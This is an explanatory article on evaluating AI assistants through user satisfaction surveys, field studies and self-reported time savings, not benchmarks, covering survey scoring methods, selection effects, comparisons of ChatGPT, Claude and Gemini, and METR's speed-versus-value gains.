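# Judging AI assistants by how useful people find them: surveys, field studies and what they show about capability

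## Why judge an AI assistant by its users and not by a benchmark?

An AI assistant is a program that responds to requests in ordinary language, such as drafting a letter, explaining a contract or finding a mistake in a spreadsheet. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which companies train on very large amounts of text and replace every few months. To find out whether a new model is better than the old one, people usually look first at benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and a tester runs the model on it without a real user. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. In SWE-bench, the model tries to fix faults in existing software, and automatic tests check the result.

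Benchmarks are cheap and quick to run, and they are the same for every model. But they test what a model does alone, while most people choose what to ask, read the answer, discard part of it and fix the rest. To find out whether an assistant leaves people better off, researchers can study reported usefulness, which is how much users say it helps them, in a rating, an estimate of time saved or a vote. They can also record time, accuracy or output directly to study measured benefit, which is the difference the assistant makes regardless of what users think of it. Both differ from capability, which is what the model is able to do.

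### A complaint from 2025

In the spring of 2025, Dean Valentine, a co-founder of a security company, published a complaint that other developers recognised. *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit* (Romero, 2025) summed it up as a huge gap between models' gains on benchmarks and their competence in the real world.

The company, ZeroPath, sells a scanner that reads a client's source code and looks for security holes. Its engineers can swap in each new model and see what changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, improved the scanner a lot. It made fewer basic mistakes and soon scored close to the maximum on the company's internal tests. Published scores kept rising after that, but later Claude releases brought the scanner a small improvement and then a smaller one. OpenAI's new reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before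 they answer, brought no improvement that Valentine could detect.

Valentine considered several explanations. Developers might be training on the answers, since most of the benchmarks they advertise have public test questions. The benchmarks might also be too much like school exams, with short, self-contained problems, while a security reviewer has to navigate a code base too large for the model to take in at once, work out what the application is supposed to protect, and find where the protection fails. Or the models might be intelligent enough but work poorly as parts of a larger system. ZeroPath's clients, overworked security engineers, wanted to hear only about vulnerabilities that mattered in a live product. The models kept reporting speculative ones even after the company explained this at length, which Valentine attributed to training that rewards sounding smart in conversation.

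Readers who replied to the post disagreed. An employee of Google DeepMind described the company's defences against leaked test questions, admitted that it does tune its models towards prominent benchmarks, and thought that scores had mostly stopped predicting usefulness. Another reader pointed to a small search company that keeps its test questions private and still ranks the models much as the public leaderboards do, which suggests that cheating is not the full explanation. Another developer of security tools had seen the same plateau but suspected that the reasoning models needed different instructions, which that team had not yet worked out. An evaluator at OpenAI preferred to call the gains "narrow", because they were overwhelming in mathematics and tightly defined coding but how far they carried over to vaguer work was an open question. A consultant reported the opposite experience,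 saying that within about six months assistants had gone from being worth an hour's training to being able to automate roughly half of the firm's work. Valentine later toned the post down, conceding that the wording had exaggerated the trouble with the newer models.

The post is weak evidence about models in general, because it covers one company and one kind of work, and nobody outside could inspect the tests. It is also dated. In October 2025, in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), the maintainer of the data-transfer program curl described a list of more than two hundred possible defects that an outside researcher had compiled, mostly with ZeroPath's scanner. The project already ran half a dozen conventional analysers and fixed everything they flagged, but the new list still led to about 50 separate fixes, and remarkably few of the reports were complete false alarms. Better models, better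 engineering at ZeroPath or the researcher's skill with the tool may explain this result, and nobody at curl could tell which. By August 2026, in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks itself, was treating cybersecurity as perhaps the most pressing area in which to track AI's progress.

### What people ask for and what gets tested

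Valentine's suspicion that benchmarks test the wrong things can be checked, since both the tests and much usage data are public. Miller and Tang compared the two in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (May 2025). From a Danish survey of over 18,000 workers, they took the job tasks that the survey's researchers had rated as likely to go much faster with ChatGPT and sorted them into six uses. They then checked these uses against a data set in which Anthropic had matched over four million Claude prompts to occupational tasks. The 100 most common tasks accounted for just over half of all prompts, and each fitted at least one of the six uses.

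| Use | Share of the 100 commonest tasks, weighted by usage | Benchmarks that Miller and Tang matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | SWE-bench, HumanEval, WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | none in wide use |
| Generation (drafting, ideas) | 25.5% | WritingBench, Chatbot Arena's creative writing section |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | SimpleQA, MMLU |
| Summarisation | 16.6% | MRCR, FACTS Grounding |
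| Data structuring (reformatting references, tables) | 4.0% | none in wide use |

The benchmarks that developers cited in their release notes covered only technical assistance, information retrieval and summarisation, so Miller and Tang had to look elsewhere for tests of generation. They also found that hardly any benchmark measured how much time or effort an answer saved the user.

The 58.9% for reviewing work includes some debugging, which coding benchmarks do touch. A task can count under several uses, so the shares add up to far more than 100%, and modifying software to correct errors counts as both technical assistance and reviewing work. The gap in benchmarks is clearer for tasks such as proofreading a report or checking the tone of an email. The two researchers also drew up the categories and assigned the tasks themselves, and they acknowledge that matching a prompt to an occupational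 task may oversimplify what the user wanted.

A larger comparison, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It covers 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, for agents, which are models that act step by step in a browser or on a computer. The researchers had a language model match a sample of the tasks with a US government catalogue of occupations. When human annotators checked 90 of the matches, agreement was around 90%. The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that management work is 88% digital, but it supplies only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work, which they estimate is 70% digital, supplies 0.3%. They attribute this mismatch to convenience, because test builders favour work that they can describe in a few lines and check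 automatically.

Ehud Reiter, who works on evaluation and on AI for patients, described how such a bias reinforces itself in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* (2025). Models sometimes write things that upset patients. No standard benchmark tests for tact, so improvements in tact attract little notice, and few people then want to fund a benchmark for it. Reiter wants more human evaluation and more measurement of effects in actual use.

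One reason to worry less about coverage is that, according to Epoch AI, scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across nominally different fields. A mathematics score may therefore carry some information about legal work too. Epoch leaves open whether this is because models have something like a general ability or because companies simply buy training data for every field at once. Either way, the correlation is between benchmarks, so it cannot by itself show that a lawyer gets more work done.

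### Testing the person and the model together

Epoch's polling suggests that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. Someone has to do the rest and combine it with the AI's work. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that evaluators should test the person and the AI together, measuring how much more effectively a person can reach a goal with an AI than without one.

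Kulveit and colleagues argue that calling a problem solved once a machine beats a human at it steers development towards replacing people, which they think is bad for wages and for human control. Their other argument, about measurement, doesn't depend on this one. A good collaborator asks when a request is unclear, admits doubt and adjusts to what its partner already knows, but an exam with fixed answers gives little credit for any of this. The paper cites work by Bansal and co-authors in which making a model more accurate could make the human–AI team less effective, because people found the more complex model harder to predict.

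Kulveit and colleagues would keep the existing benchmarks, in a scheme with three tiers:

1. Standalone benchmarks screen models for basic ability, quickly and at low cost.
2. Substitutes for human participants, such as AI models trained to imitate users, let designers try out ways of working together at moderate cost.
3. Real participants take part when a system approaches deployment, or when a new field needs a baseline.

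The obvious objection to studies with people is that they are slow and expensive. A benchmark can be run at any time, but a study with people needs ethical approval, recruitment and supervision, and the model may be out of date by the time it ends. Kulveit and colleagues reply that laboratories could share platforms and hire participants through the kind of market that already serves clinical trials. They cite LMArena, a public leaderboard that runs on volunteers' votes, as proof that crowds can do some of the work. They also rely on the simulated users of the middle tier, but concede that present simulations probably understate people's biases, tiredness, moods and variety. Simulated users have to be checked against real ones before anyone trusts them, so studies with people are still necessary.

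The other objection is that people differ in skill, motivation and strategy, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Psychology and medicine have long dealt with this problem. Researchers can recruit enough participants, standardise the procedure, and have each person work under both conditions so that fast workers are compared with themselves. These methods deal with noise, but they do less about a difficulty the paper itself raises. People also differ in how well they work with AI, and nobody yet has a settled way to measure this. Two careful studies of the same model could disagree only because one recruited more practised users.

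### The kinds of evidence

An insurance office might give its clerks an assistant for writing claim reports. A clerk who gives an answer four stars out of five is rating her satisfaction. If she says in a survey that her last report took half an hour less than usual, she is estimating the time saved.

The office's software may also log each prompt and each draft that she accepts. Records of behaviour that software collects automatically are called telemetry, and Anthropic's four million prompts are a large example. Telemetry shows what people did with the assistant but not whether it was useful to them.

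In a task-completion study, a researcher gives a claims clerk a claim whose correct settlement is known and records whether she reaches it with the assistant's help. The results depend heavily on what counts as finishing the task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, which forecasts when AI will manage particular parts of a researcher's own job, counts a task as finished only if the result is good enough to want to use in practice. The AI worked almost entirely alone in that test, but the standard suits work with an assistant just as well.

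None of these methods alone shows what the assistant changed. That requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person and task without the assistant, and nobody can observe it. Once the clerk has written the report, she cannot write it again for the first time, so when she answers "half an hour" she is comparing the morning she remembers with an imagined morning without the assistant.

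A randomised trial gets around this by letting chance decide which people or tasks get the assistant. If a coin is tossed for each incoming claim, then with enough claims, long and short ones are spread about evenly over the two groups, as are Monday and Friday ones. Any remaining difference between the averages is then mostly due to the assistant. If the reports take 60 minutes on average without it and 50 with it, the measured benefit is 10 minutes. If the clerks believe they save 30, the perception gap is 20 minutes. This gap is reported usefulness minus measured benefit, in the same unit and for the same work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has run trials of this sort with software developers.

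Kulveit and colleagues propose a fuller version for programming, in which participants would fix real bugs from public software projects. Some people would work alone and others with an AI, either live or by handing work back and forth. The AI would also work on the bugs alone. The people working alone would show what happens without the AI's help, and the AI's solo results would measure its capability, so one experiment would yield both quantities and show how far apart they are.

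Chance also leaves some unevenness behind, and the confidence interval expresses how much. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would catch the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For two groups of n reports each, whose times scatter around the average with a standard deviation s, it is roughly

difference ± 2 × s × √(2/n)

With 20 reports in each group and a standard deviation of 24 minutes, the measured saving of 10 minutes has a margin of error of about 15 minutes either way. The assistant could plausibly save the clerks 25 minutes or slow them down by 5. Four times as many reports would halve the margin, giving an interval of about 2 to 18 minutes. An interval that includes zero therefore does not prove that the assistant is useless, because the study may have been too small to detect a saving.

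Collecting more data does not fix a selection effect, an error that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. If only the enthusiastic clerks answer the survey, a thousand answers mislead as badly as fifty. Anthropic's data on Claude use probably have this problem. Miller and Tang cite a survey in which 88% of employees who use AI at work have non-technical jobs, yet nearly two-thirds of the heavily used prompts in the Claude data concern technical assistance. They suspect that programmers send many prompts in a row where an office worker sends one or two, but say nobody has tested this. If they are right, counting prompts gives a quite different picture of what assistants are used for than counting people does.

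### What a user's verdict depends on

Suppose the clerks rate this year's assistant well above last year's. The model may have improved, or the vendor may have improved the product around it instead, for example with better search or better hidden instructions to the model. By Valentine's account, ZeroPath's scanner got much better for months through ordinary engineering, while new models contributed little.

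The clerks have also had a year's practice, and have probably learned which reports to give the assistant and which to write themselves. Kulveit and colleagues consider users' skill with AI a particularly important confounder, a factor that can be mistaken for the effect under study. They make the same point about Anthropic's figures on how long a task Claude can complete in real sessions. Users pick tasks that suit the AI, correct its output and solve parts of the problem themselves, so both contribute to the success.

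Miller and Tang describe satisfaction as the fit between what a conversation delivers and what the user expected. On their account, a rating can fall while the assistant gets better, if expectations rise faster. The clerks can also be wrong, as with the 30 minutes that were really 10.

Reported usefulness depends on the model's capability, the product around it, the user's skill, the choice of tasks, expectations and errors of judgement. Ratings alone are not enough to tell how much of a change in reported usefulness came from the model's capability.

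## How do satisfaction surveys score assistants, and do they agree?

The large satisfaction surveys began covering AI assistants only recently. MeasuringU, a company that studies how people experience software, first included them in early 2025, and the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) published its first scores for them in 2026. Both use methods developed for other products. Pollsters and independent researchers have also run surveys, and the results differ on which assistant has the most satisfied users. They differ partly because of the products and the people who use them, and partly because of the arithmetic that turns opinions into a score.

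### From an opinion to a number

The shortest questionnaires have a single question. *Linking User Experience and Business Outcomes* (Werning, Escalona and Hinderks) gives the usual form, in which people rate their satisfaction with a product from 1 to 5. Even with one question, a researcher has to choose how to summarise the answers. Suppose ten clerks in the insurance office rate their assistant. Four answer 5, four answer 4, one answers 3 and one answers 1.

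| Summary of the same ten answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 4.0 out of 5 |
| Average, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 100 | 75 |
| Share who are satisfied (4 or 5) | 80% |
| Share satisfied minus share dissatisfied (1 or 2) | +70 |
| Share who answer 5 minus share dissatisfied | +30 |

Surveys of assistants summarise people's ratings in several ways, so a score of 73 from one organisation and 46 from another may reflect similar opinions.

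Satisfaction is also broader than usefulness, since it can depend on price, speed and looks. In 1989 the information-systems researcher Fred Davis defined perceived usefulness as how much a person believes a system would improve their performance at work. He argued that perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use together shape whether people intend to use a system. Perceived usefulness can be wrong, like the clerks' estimate of 30 minutes saved. Davis wanted to predict whether people would take up a system, and mistaken beliefs affect that too.

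John Brooke's System Usability Scale focuses on ease of use. Respondents rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered statements are favourable ("I thought the system was easy to use") and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable ("I found the system very cumbersome to use"). The scorer subtracts 1 from each favourable rating and subtracts each unfavourable rating from 5, so every statement contributes 0 to 4 points. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. A respondent who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one gets 3 points per statement, for a score of 10 × 3 × 2.5 = 75.

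That is a good score, even though the clerk agreed only mildly. In *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software* (2025), Lewis and Sauro give an average score of 68 for more than 500 products. Their curve for converting scores to letter grades draws on 446 earlier studies, according to *Avenir-UX* (2026). But none of the ten statements is about whether the system's answers are right. *DIYHealth Suite* (2026) reports a score of 87 from 36 people for an assistant that gives health advice at home. That score shows that they found the assistant pleasant to use, but the quality of its advice needs a separate test.

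MeasuringU also uses a two-item questionnaire, the UX-Lite, which covers both of the beliefs Davis defined. Respondents rate "This product's features meet my needs" and "This product is easy to use" from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 from each rating, adding the results and multiplying by 12.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. For example, a 4 for needs and a 5 for ease give 87.5. The usefulness item is looser than Davis's definition, because a product can meet someone's needs without improving their work.

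The Net Promoter Score comes from a different question: how likely are you to recommend this product to a friend or colleague, from 0 to 10? People who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, and people who answer 0 to 6 are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. If 25 out of 50 people are promoters and 5 are detractors, the score is 50 − 10 = +40. The other 20, who answered 7 or 8, count only toward the total. Because of these cut-offs, a product's score jumps from 0 to +100 if everyone's answer rises from 8 to 9.

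They also make the score noisy. To find the margin of error, count each promoter as +1, each detractor as −1 and everyone else as 0. With p for the share of promoters, d for the share of detractors and n for the number of people, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √((p + d − (p − d)²) / n)

In the example, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.44 / 50), or about 0.18. That is 18 points either way, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 58. If two products are compared with 50 such users each, the margin on the difference is about 26 points. Detecting a difference of 4 points would take roughly 2,100 users of each product.

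These general scores carry some information about perceived usefulness. In October 2024, Werning and colleagues asked 146 chatbot users, recruited through the research website Prolific, to rate a chatbot's usefulness, content, appeal and trustworthiness, and how stimulating it was. With the other ratings held constant, only usefulness predicted satisfaction, while both usefulness and general appeal predicted willingness to recommend. The ratings explained about 39% of the variation in satisfaction and 43% of the variation in recommendation, leaving most of the variation in both unexplained. And since each person gave all the answers in one sitting, a good mood could have raised them together.

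### The results side by side

Lewis and Sauro surveyed 153 people in the United States in January and February 2025, of whom 54 rated ChatGPT, 49 Claude and 50 Gemini. MeasuringU repeated the survey in May 2026 with 420 US users and added Grok. *You Finally Have a Yardstick for AI Chat*, Scott's news brief for product designers, summarises the results.

ACSI surveyed 2,711 Americans in March 2026. Its standard index combines customers' overall satisfaction, how the product compares with their expectations, and how it compares with an ideal product. ACSI's *Americans Are Split on AI* (2026) reports an average score of 73 out of 100 for six assistants, the same as for energy utilities.

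The polling company YouGov asks current and former users of an assistant whether they are satisfied or dissatisfied with it, then subtracts the dissatisfied share from the satisfied share. *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?* (Sellers, 2026) reports the British results for March to July 2026, and *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with* (Sellers) reports the American results for February to July.

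Three independent researchers, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), ran the remaining survey in late 2025 and reported it in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They collected 388 responses, mostly through Reddit forums about technology and through professional networks. Respondents gave each assistant they had used in the past six months a rating from 1 to 5. The product scores come from a second wave of 237 people, of whom 139 rated ChatGPT, 88 rated Gemini and 45 rated Claude.

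| Survey | Measure | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeasuringU, US, early 2025 | Net Promoter Score | 39 | 43 | between 39 and 43 |
| MeasuringU, US, early 2025 | UX-Lite (0–100) | 81.5 | 77.3 | 84.5 |
| Awan and colleagues, 37 countries, late 2025 | Average rating (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.80 | 3.51 |
| ACSI, US, March 2026 | Satisfaction index (0–100) | 73 | 73 | 76 |
| MeasuringU, US, May 2026 | Net Promoter Score | 7 | 28 | not in Scott's summary |
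| YouGov, UK, March–July 2026 | Satisfied minus dissatisfied | 46.0 | 56.2 | 46.5 |
| YouGov, US, February–July 2026 | Satisfied minus dissatisfied | 53.5 | 59.3 | 51.3 |

Claude comes first in five rows and Gemini in two, but many of these differences are too small to be meaningful. In MeasuringU's 2025 survey, the 4-point spread in recommendation and the differences on the System Usability Scale were well within the margin of error. Only Gemini's lead over Claude on the UX-Lite was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.05). Scott reports that in 2026 the products were again too close to separate on either usability measure.

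Claude's 21-point lead over ChatGPT in the 2026 recommendation scores looks more solid, but Scott gives neither the group sizes nor a significance test for it. If the 420 users were evenly divided among the four products, and between 30% and 50% of each group answered 7 or 8, the margin of error on the difference would be 18 to 22 points. The lead would then be at the edge of what chance could produce. Four products also make six possible pairs, which makes it more likely that at least one pair shows a large gap by chance. Claude's lead widened because ChatGPT's score fell by 32 points while Claude's fell by 15, and rising expectations may have contributed to both falls.

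Awan and colleagues found that ratings differed overall among the seven products in their survey, mainly because users of Meta's Llama rated it poorly. After correcting for 21 pairwise comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two products. Claude led ChatGPT by 0.02 points on the five-point scale, or half a point out of 100.

ACSI's report gives no margins of error. Only 44% of its respondents had used AI recently, which leaves about 1,190 people for six products. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 6% of US adults said in February that they ever use Claude. At that rate, ACSI's full sample would include about 160 Claude users. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, Claude's average would have a margin of error of about 3 points, as large as the gap between Claude and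 Gemini.

YouGov's groups are larger. Each American score is based on more than 530 current and former users, which implies a margin of error of 4 to 7 points for an assistant with Claude's score. Claude's lead of about 6 points over ChatGPT in the United States is therefore doubtful by itself. Its lead of about 10 points in Britain is stronger evidence if the British groups are of similar size, and the case for a real lead is stronger because Claude ranks first in both countries.

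### How the question changes the order

In MeasuringU's surveys, the top-ranked product depended on the question, even though the same people answered all of them. In 2025 Claude had the highest recommendation score of the three products and the lowest UX-Lite score. In 2026 ChatGPT had the highest UX-Lite score of the four products, at 83.3, but was far behind Claude on recommendation. The UX-Lite gaps were mostly within the margin of error, so they don't show that ChatGPT is easier to use or more useful.

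According to Scott, users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok complained most about accuracy, while Claude's users complained about usage limits and misread prompts. Someone might recommend an assistant for its good answers but still mark it down for its usage limits.

The contrast is sharper in YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), which covers the same five months as the British satisfaction scores. YouGov asked people who use AI which assistants they would consider using, and then which of those they preferred. ChatGPT came first with 30.0% and Claude fifth with 4.3%, behind Amazon's Alexa. A preference share depends on how many people choose an assistant, so being widely known raises it, whereas a satisfaction score includes only people who have tried the assistant.

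Some scores that appear to measure quality also depend on how well known an assistant is. YouGov asked all AI users which assistants give accurate information and which give inaccurate information, then subtracted the second share from the first. ChatGPT scored 7.3 and Claude 1.9. But only 36.6% of those users had heard of Claude, compared with 92.7% for ChatGPT, and people who have never heard of an assistant add nothing to either share. Among people who had heard of each assistant, Claude scored 5.2 and ChatGPT about 7.9, so half of the original gap came from differences in awareness.

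### People who have stopped using the product

Most satisfaction surveys question only current or recent users. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn what customers think today, but it creates a selection effect by leaving out people who disliked the product and gave it up. Suppose an assistant has 100 users, of whom 70 are satisfied and 30 dissatisfied, for a net score of +40. If 20 of the dissatisfied users leave, the net score among the remaining 80 rises to +75, although the assistant has not improved.

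YouGov's British figures show how large the effect can be. As Sellers reports, ChatGPT scored 66.6 among current users and 2.9 among former ones. YouGov's own report, which TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* quotes, puts the gap at 63.7 points and names it as the widest of any assistant, with DeepSeek and Grok close behind. The scores also allow a rough estimate of how many of the people rating each assistant still used it. If YouGov simply pools the two groups, and w is the share of current users, then

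overall score = w × current users' score + (1 − w) × former users' score

| Assistant (UK) | Current users | Former users | Everyone who has used it | Implied share of current users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 77.2 | 14.7 | 35.1 | 33% |
| Claude | 74.5 | 21.8 | 56.2 | 65% |
| ChatGPT | 66.6 | 2.9 | 46.0 | 68% |
| Grok | 57.7 | −4.7 | 24.6 | 47% |

YouGov counts former users as well as current ones, which lowers ChatGPT's score by about 21 points. DeepSeek would be the best-liked assistant in Britain if only current users were counted, but it drops to seventh when former users are included, apparently because two-thirds of the people who had tried it no longer used it.

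The figures compare two groups of people in the same months, so they cannot show how satisfaction changes once the novelty fades, which is how Sellers interprets the gap. Some of ChatGPT's former users may have disliked it from the start, and others may have left for reasons unrelated to quality, such as joining an employer that supplies a different assistant. Former users also remember the version they gave up, which might be a model that OpenAI replaced a year ago. Including them corrects for the absence of critics who have left, but it also mixes in opinions of an older product.

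The surveys by MeasuringU, ACSI and Awan and colleagues all concentrate on current or recent users, so they probably overstate satisfaction with every assistant to some extent. Awan and colleagues suspect this in their own data, where people who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it, as would be expected if unhappy users had stopped using it. The size of the bias may differ between products, because leaving out people who quit raises scores most for an assistant that many people try once and abandon.

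### Who answers

Besides former users, surveys can miss people who use an assistant without much interest in it. Parks Associates' *Consumer AI Misses the Mark* found an average Net Promoter Score of about −1 for AI products in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 6 for home internet providers and 44 for smartphones, in a demographically representative survey of 4,000 US households with internet access. The three assistants MeasuringU surveyed had scored around 40 at the start of the same year.

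The two results differ partly because the surveys covered different products. Parks Associates included Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI, which people may use simply because they came with the phone, while MeasuringU covered assistants that people usually seek out. The samples differ too. Most of MeasuringU's respondents belonged to an online pool of survey participants, and 71% were under 45. Some of the difference may reflect a real decline during 2025, since MeasuringU's score for ChatGPT had dropped to 7 by May 2026.

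Despite the −1, nearly 60% of the users Parks Associates surveyed agreed that they like, enjoy and appreciate AI. A satisfied person who rates their likelihood of recommending it at 6 still counts as a detractor, and someone might enjoy an assistant but hesitate to recommend it to a friend who worries about privacy.

App-store reviews come from people who chose to write them. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) analysed 17,012 English reviews of six assistants, the latest from May 2026. The resulting ranking nearly reverses YouGov's. Copilot had the highest average rating, at 3.99 stars, ChatGPT had 3.86, Gemini had 3.50, and Claude came last with 3.19.

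Much of this may come from how they built the data set. They discarded reviews shorter than ten words because their software needed more text to work with. This removed 66% of the English reviews, including a disproportionate amount of brief praise. The filters kept about half of the reviews collected for Claude but only a tenth of those for Gemini. The stars also measure more than the quality of the answers. Reviews about advertisements were 91% negative, and those about signing in were 89% negative.

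### Rival products have different users

Even a perfect sample of each assistant's users would not make the scores comparable, because different people choose different assistants. Lewis and Sauro counted how many of ten technical activities each person ticked on a checklist. ChatGPT's users averaged 4.7, Gemini's 5.8 and Claude's 7.0, and all three differences were statistically significant. In this survey, the assistants differed more clearly in who used them than in how well people rated them.

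Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, found a similar pattern in June 2026 among 1,999 US adults who use AI. The average age was 33 for people who mainly used Claude, 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. Age matters because Generation Z gave AI a satisfaction score of 69 in ACSI's survey, while each older generation gave it 74. ACSI also found that younger people lean towards ChatGPT and Grok, and older people towards Gemini and Copilot.

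Differences in users' ages could explain part of Gemini's three-point lead over ChatGPT in the survey. Suppose the two assistants were equally good, and every Generation Z user scored both at 69 while everyone else scored both at 74. If Generation Z made up 40% of ChatGPT's users and 15% of Gemini's, ChatGPT would average 72 and Gemini just over 73, a gap of more than a point from age alone. These figures are invented, and the true shares may be quite different. ACSI does not adjust its published scores for users' ages.

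Correcting for skill is harder, because it isn't clear whether experience raises or lowers ratings. Werning and colleagues found that people who used their chatbot more often were somewhat less satisfied with it, but in Awan and colleagues' survey, daily users of ChatGPT rated it 3.89 and less frequent users 3.28. Practised users may notice more mistakes, but they may also know how to avoid them, and people who like an assistant have a reason to use it more. Lewis and Sauro left the adjustment for technical skill to later work.

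People also use different assistants for different work. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding but for only 7% of users overall, so its satisfaction score largely reflects help with programming. When Awan and colleagues asked about particular uses, Claude averaged 4.00 for technical tasks and 3.14 for creating content, while ChatGPT averaged 3.65 and 3.46. Based on these averages, someone who spends 80% of their time on technical tasks and the rest on content would rate Claude at 3.83 and ChatGPT at 3.61. With the proportions reversed, ChatGPT would lead by 3.50 to 3.31. Fewer than 50 people rated Claude, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a different mix of work may be enough to explain a better overall score.

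Ratings also vary with which assistant people used first. Awan and colleagues found that people who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while those who had come to it after another assistant rated it 2.82. That 1.34-point gap is larger than any gap between products in the survey. The researchers suspect that people judge later assistants against their first. People who started elsewhere may instead have come to ChatGPT with unusual needs, or kept it only as a backup.

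Paying users can rate an assistant differently from its users overall. ACSI found that people who pay for ChatGPT scored it at 80, against 73 overall. Gemini's paying users gave it 82 and Claude's gave it 76, which placed Claude fifth of six among subscribers. Subscribers often get a better model and more generous limits, but they are also people who liked the assistant enough to pay for it. Awan and colleagues found no significant difference between paying and free users of ChatGPT, but with 69 people in each group, their margin of error was about 9 points on a 100-point scale, so they could easily have missed a difference as large as ACSI's.

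One way to reduce the problem is to have the same people judge several products. Most of Awan and colleagues' respondents used more than one assistant and rated each, which would have allowed a comparison within each person, but the significance tests treat the ratings as if they came from separate groups. Zou did compare within people, and 59% of the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT on trust placed Claude higher. But people who know both assistants are an unusual group, and many will have looked for an alternative to ChatGPT because something about it bothered them.

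Some head-to-head votes hide the product's name, which removes the influence of the brand but not the differences between the people who choose to vote. To separate an assistant's effect on ratings from that of its users, a researcher would have to assign people to rival assistants at random and ask for ratings only after they had done some of their own work with them, which none of these surveys did.

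## How much time and value do people say AI gives them at work?

Many researchers ask workers how much time AI saves them, because hours are easier to compare across surveys than satisfaction scores, which mean little without their scale. A few ask how much more valuable AI makes their work. The answers are still workers' own reports of usefulness, and they depend on how researchers ask them to imagine working without AI.

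### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and had used AI to program for 19 months. Half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

METR found participants through the code-sharing site GitHub, academic directories, the social network X, its own staff and their professional contacts. It paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts.

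With such a low response rate, a selection effect could be large. METR suspects that people who had thought a lot about AI, or held unusual views on using it, were more likely to take part.

METR wanted to separate two quantities that people easily mix up. Speed gain is how many times longer the work done with AI would have taken without it. Value gain is how many times more valuable a person's total output is with AI than without it, where "value" means whatever the person, their team or their leadership would find valuable. As METR summarises its speed question, it was about how long "these tasks" would have taken without AI. It asked about value in three ways, and the Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* prints the wording:

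- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver "equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month"?
- If your team had to replace you with "people just like you" who had no access to AI, how many would it need to hire?
- What fraction of the value you deliver now could you still produce if AI tools "became unavailable"?

The number of months and the number of copies are already multiples, but a fraction has to be inverted, so someone who could still produce half the value without AI has a value gain of 2x. One of the newsletter's two writers answered the questions about months and fractions. The writer estimated that the previous month's work would have taken perhaps five weeks instead of four without AI, and that about 80% of the value would remain without it. Both answers come to 1.25x. But the writer admitted that two of the five extra working days were for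 additions that readers might not have missed. Without those two days, the gain is about 1.15x.

In METR's survey the median speed gain was 3x, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. According to the Financial Times, people who spent less of their time coding reported smaller gains.

### Why speed gain exceeds value gain

Suppose an analyst works 160 hours a month. Without AI, she spends all of it on her core work, which yields 1 unit of value an hour, for a total of 160. AI doesn't speed up the core work, but it lets her build a data dashboard in 1 hour instead of 10. Each dashboard is worth 2 units. She now builds 40 a month, as many as her colleagues can use, and spends the other 120 hours on core work.

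| | Hours with AI | Hours for the same work without AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core work | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 40 dashboards | 40 | 400 | 80 |
| Total | 160 | 520 | 200 |

Her output has risen from 160 to 200 units, a value gain of 1.25x. The same work would have taken her 520 hours without AI, so her speed gain is 520/160, or 3.25x. Both figures are correct. The speed gain is larger because it includes 360 hours saved on dashboards, which she would never have spent on them without AI. Each dashboard would have taken 10 hours and yielded only 0.2 units an hour, so her core work was a much better use of her time.

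Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that this ordering holds quite generally. For each task, let t₀ and t₁ be the time it takes without and with AI, and let x₀ and x₁ be how often the person does it without and with AI. Adding up over all tasks gives two speed gains, one for the work people used to do and one for the work they do now:

speed gain on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

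speed gain on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

The value gain lies between the speed gain on old tasks and the speed gain on new tasks. For the analyst, the speed gain is 1 on old tasks, because AI makes her core work no faster, and 3.25 on new tasks.

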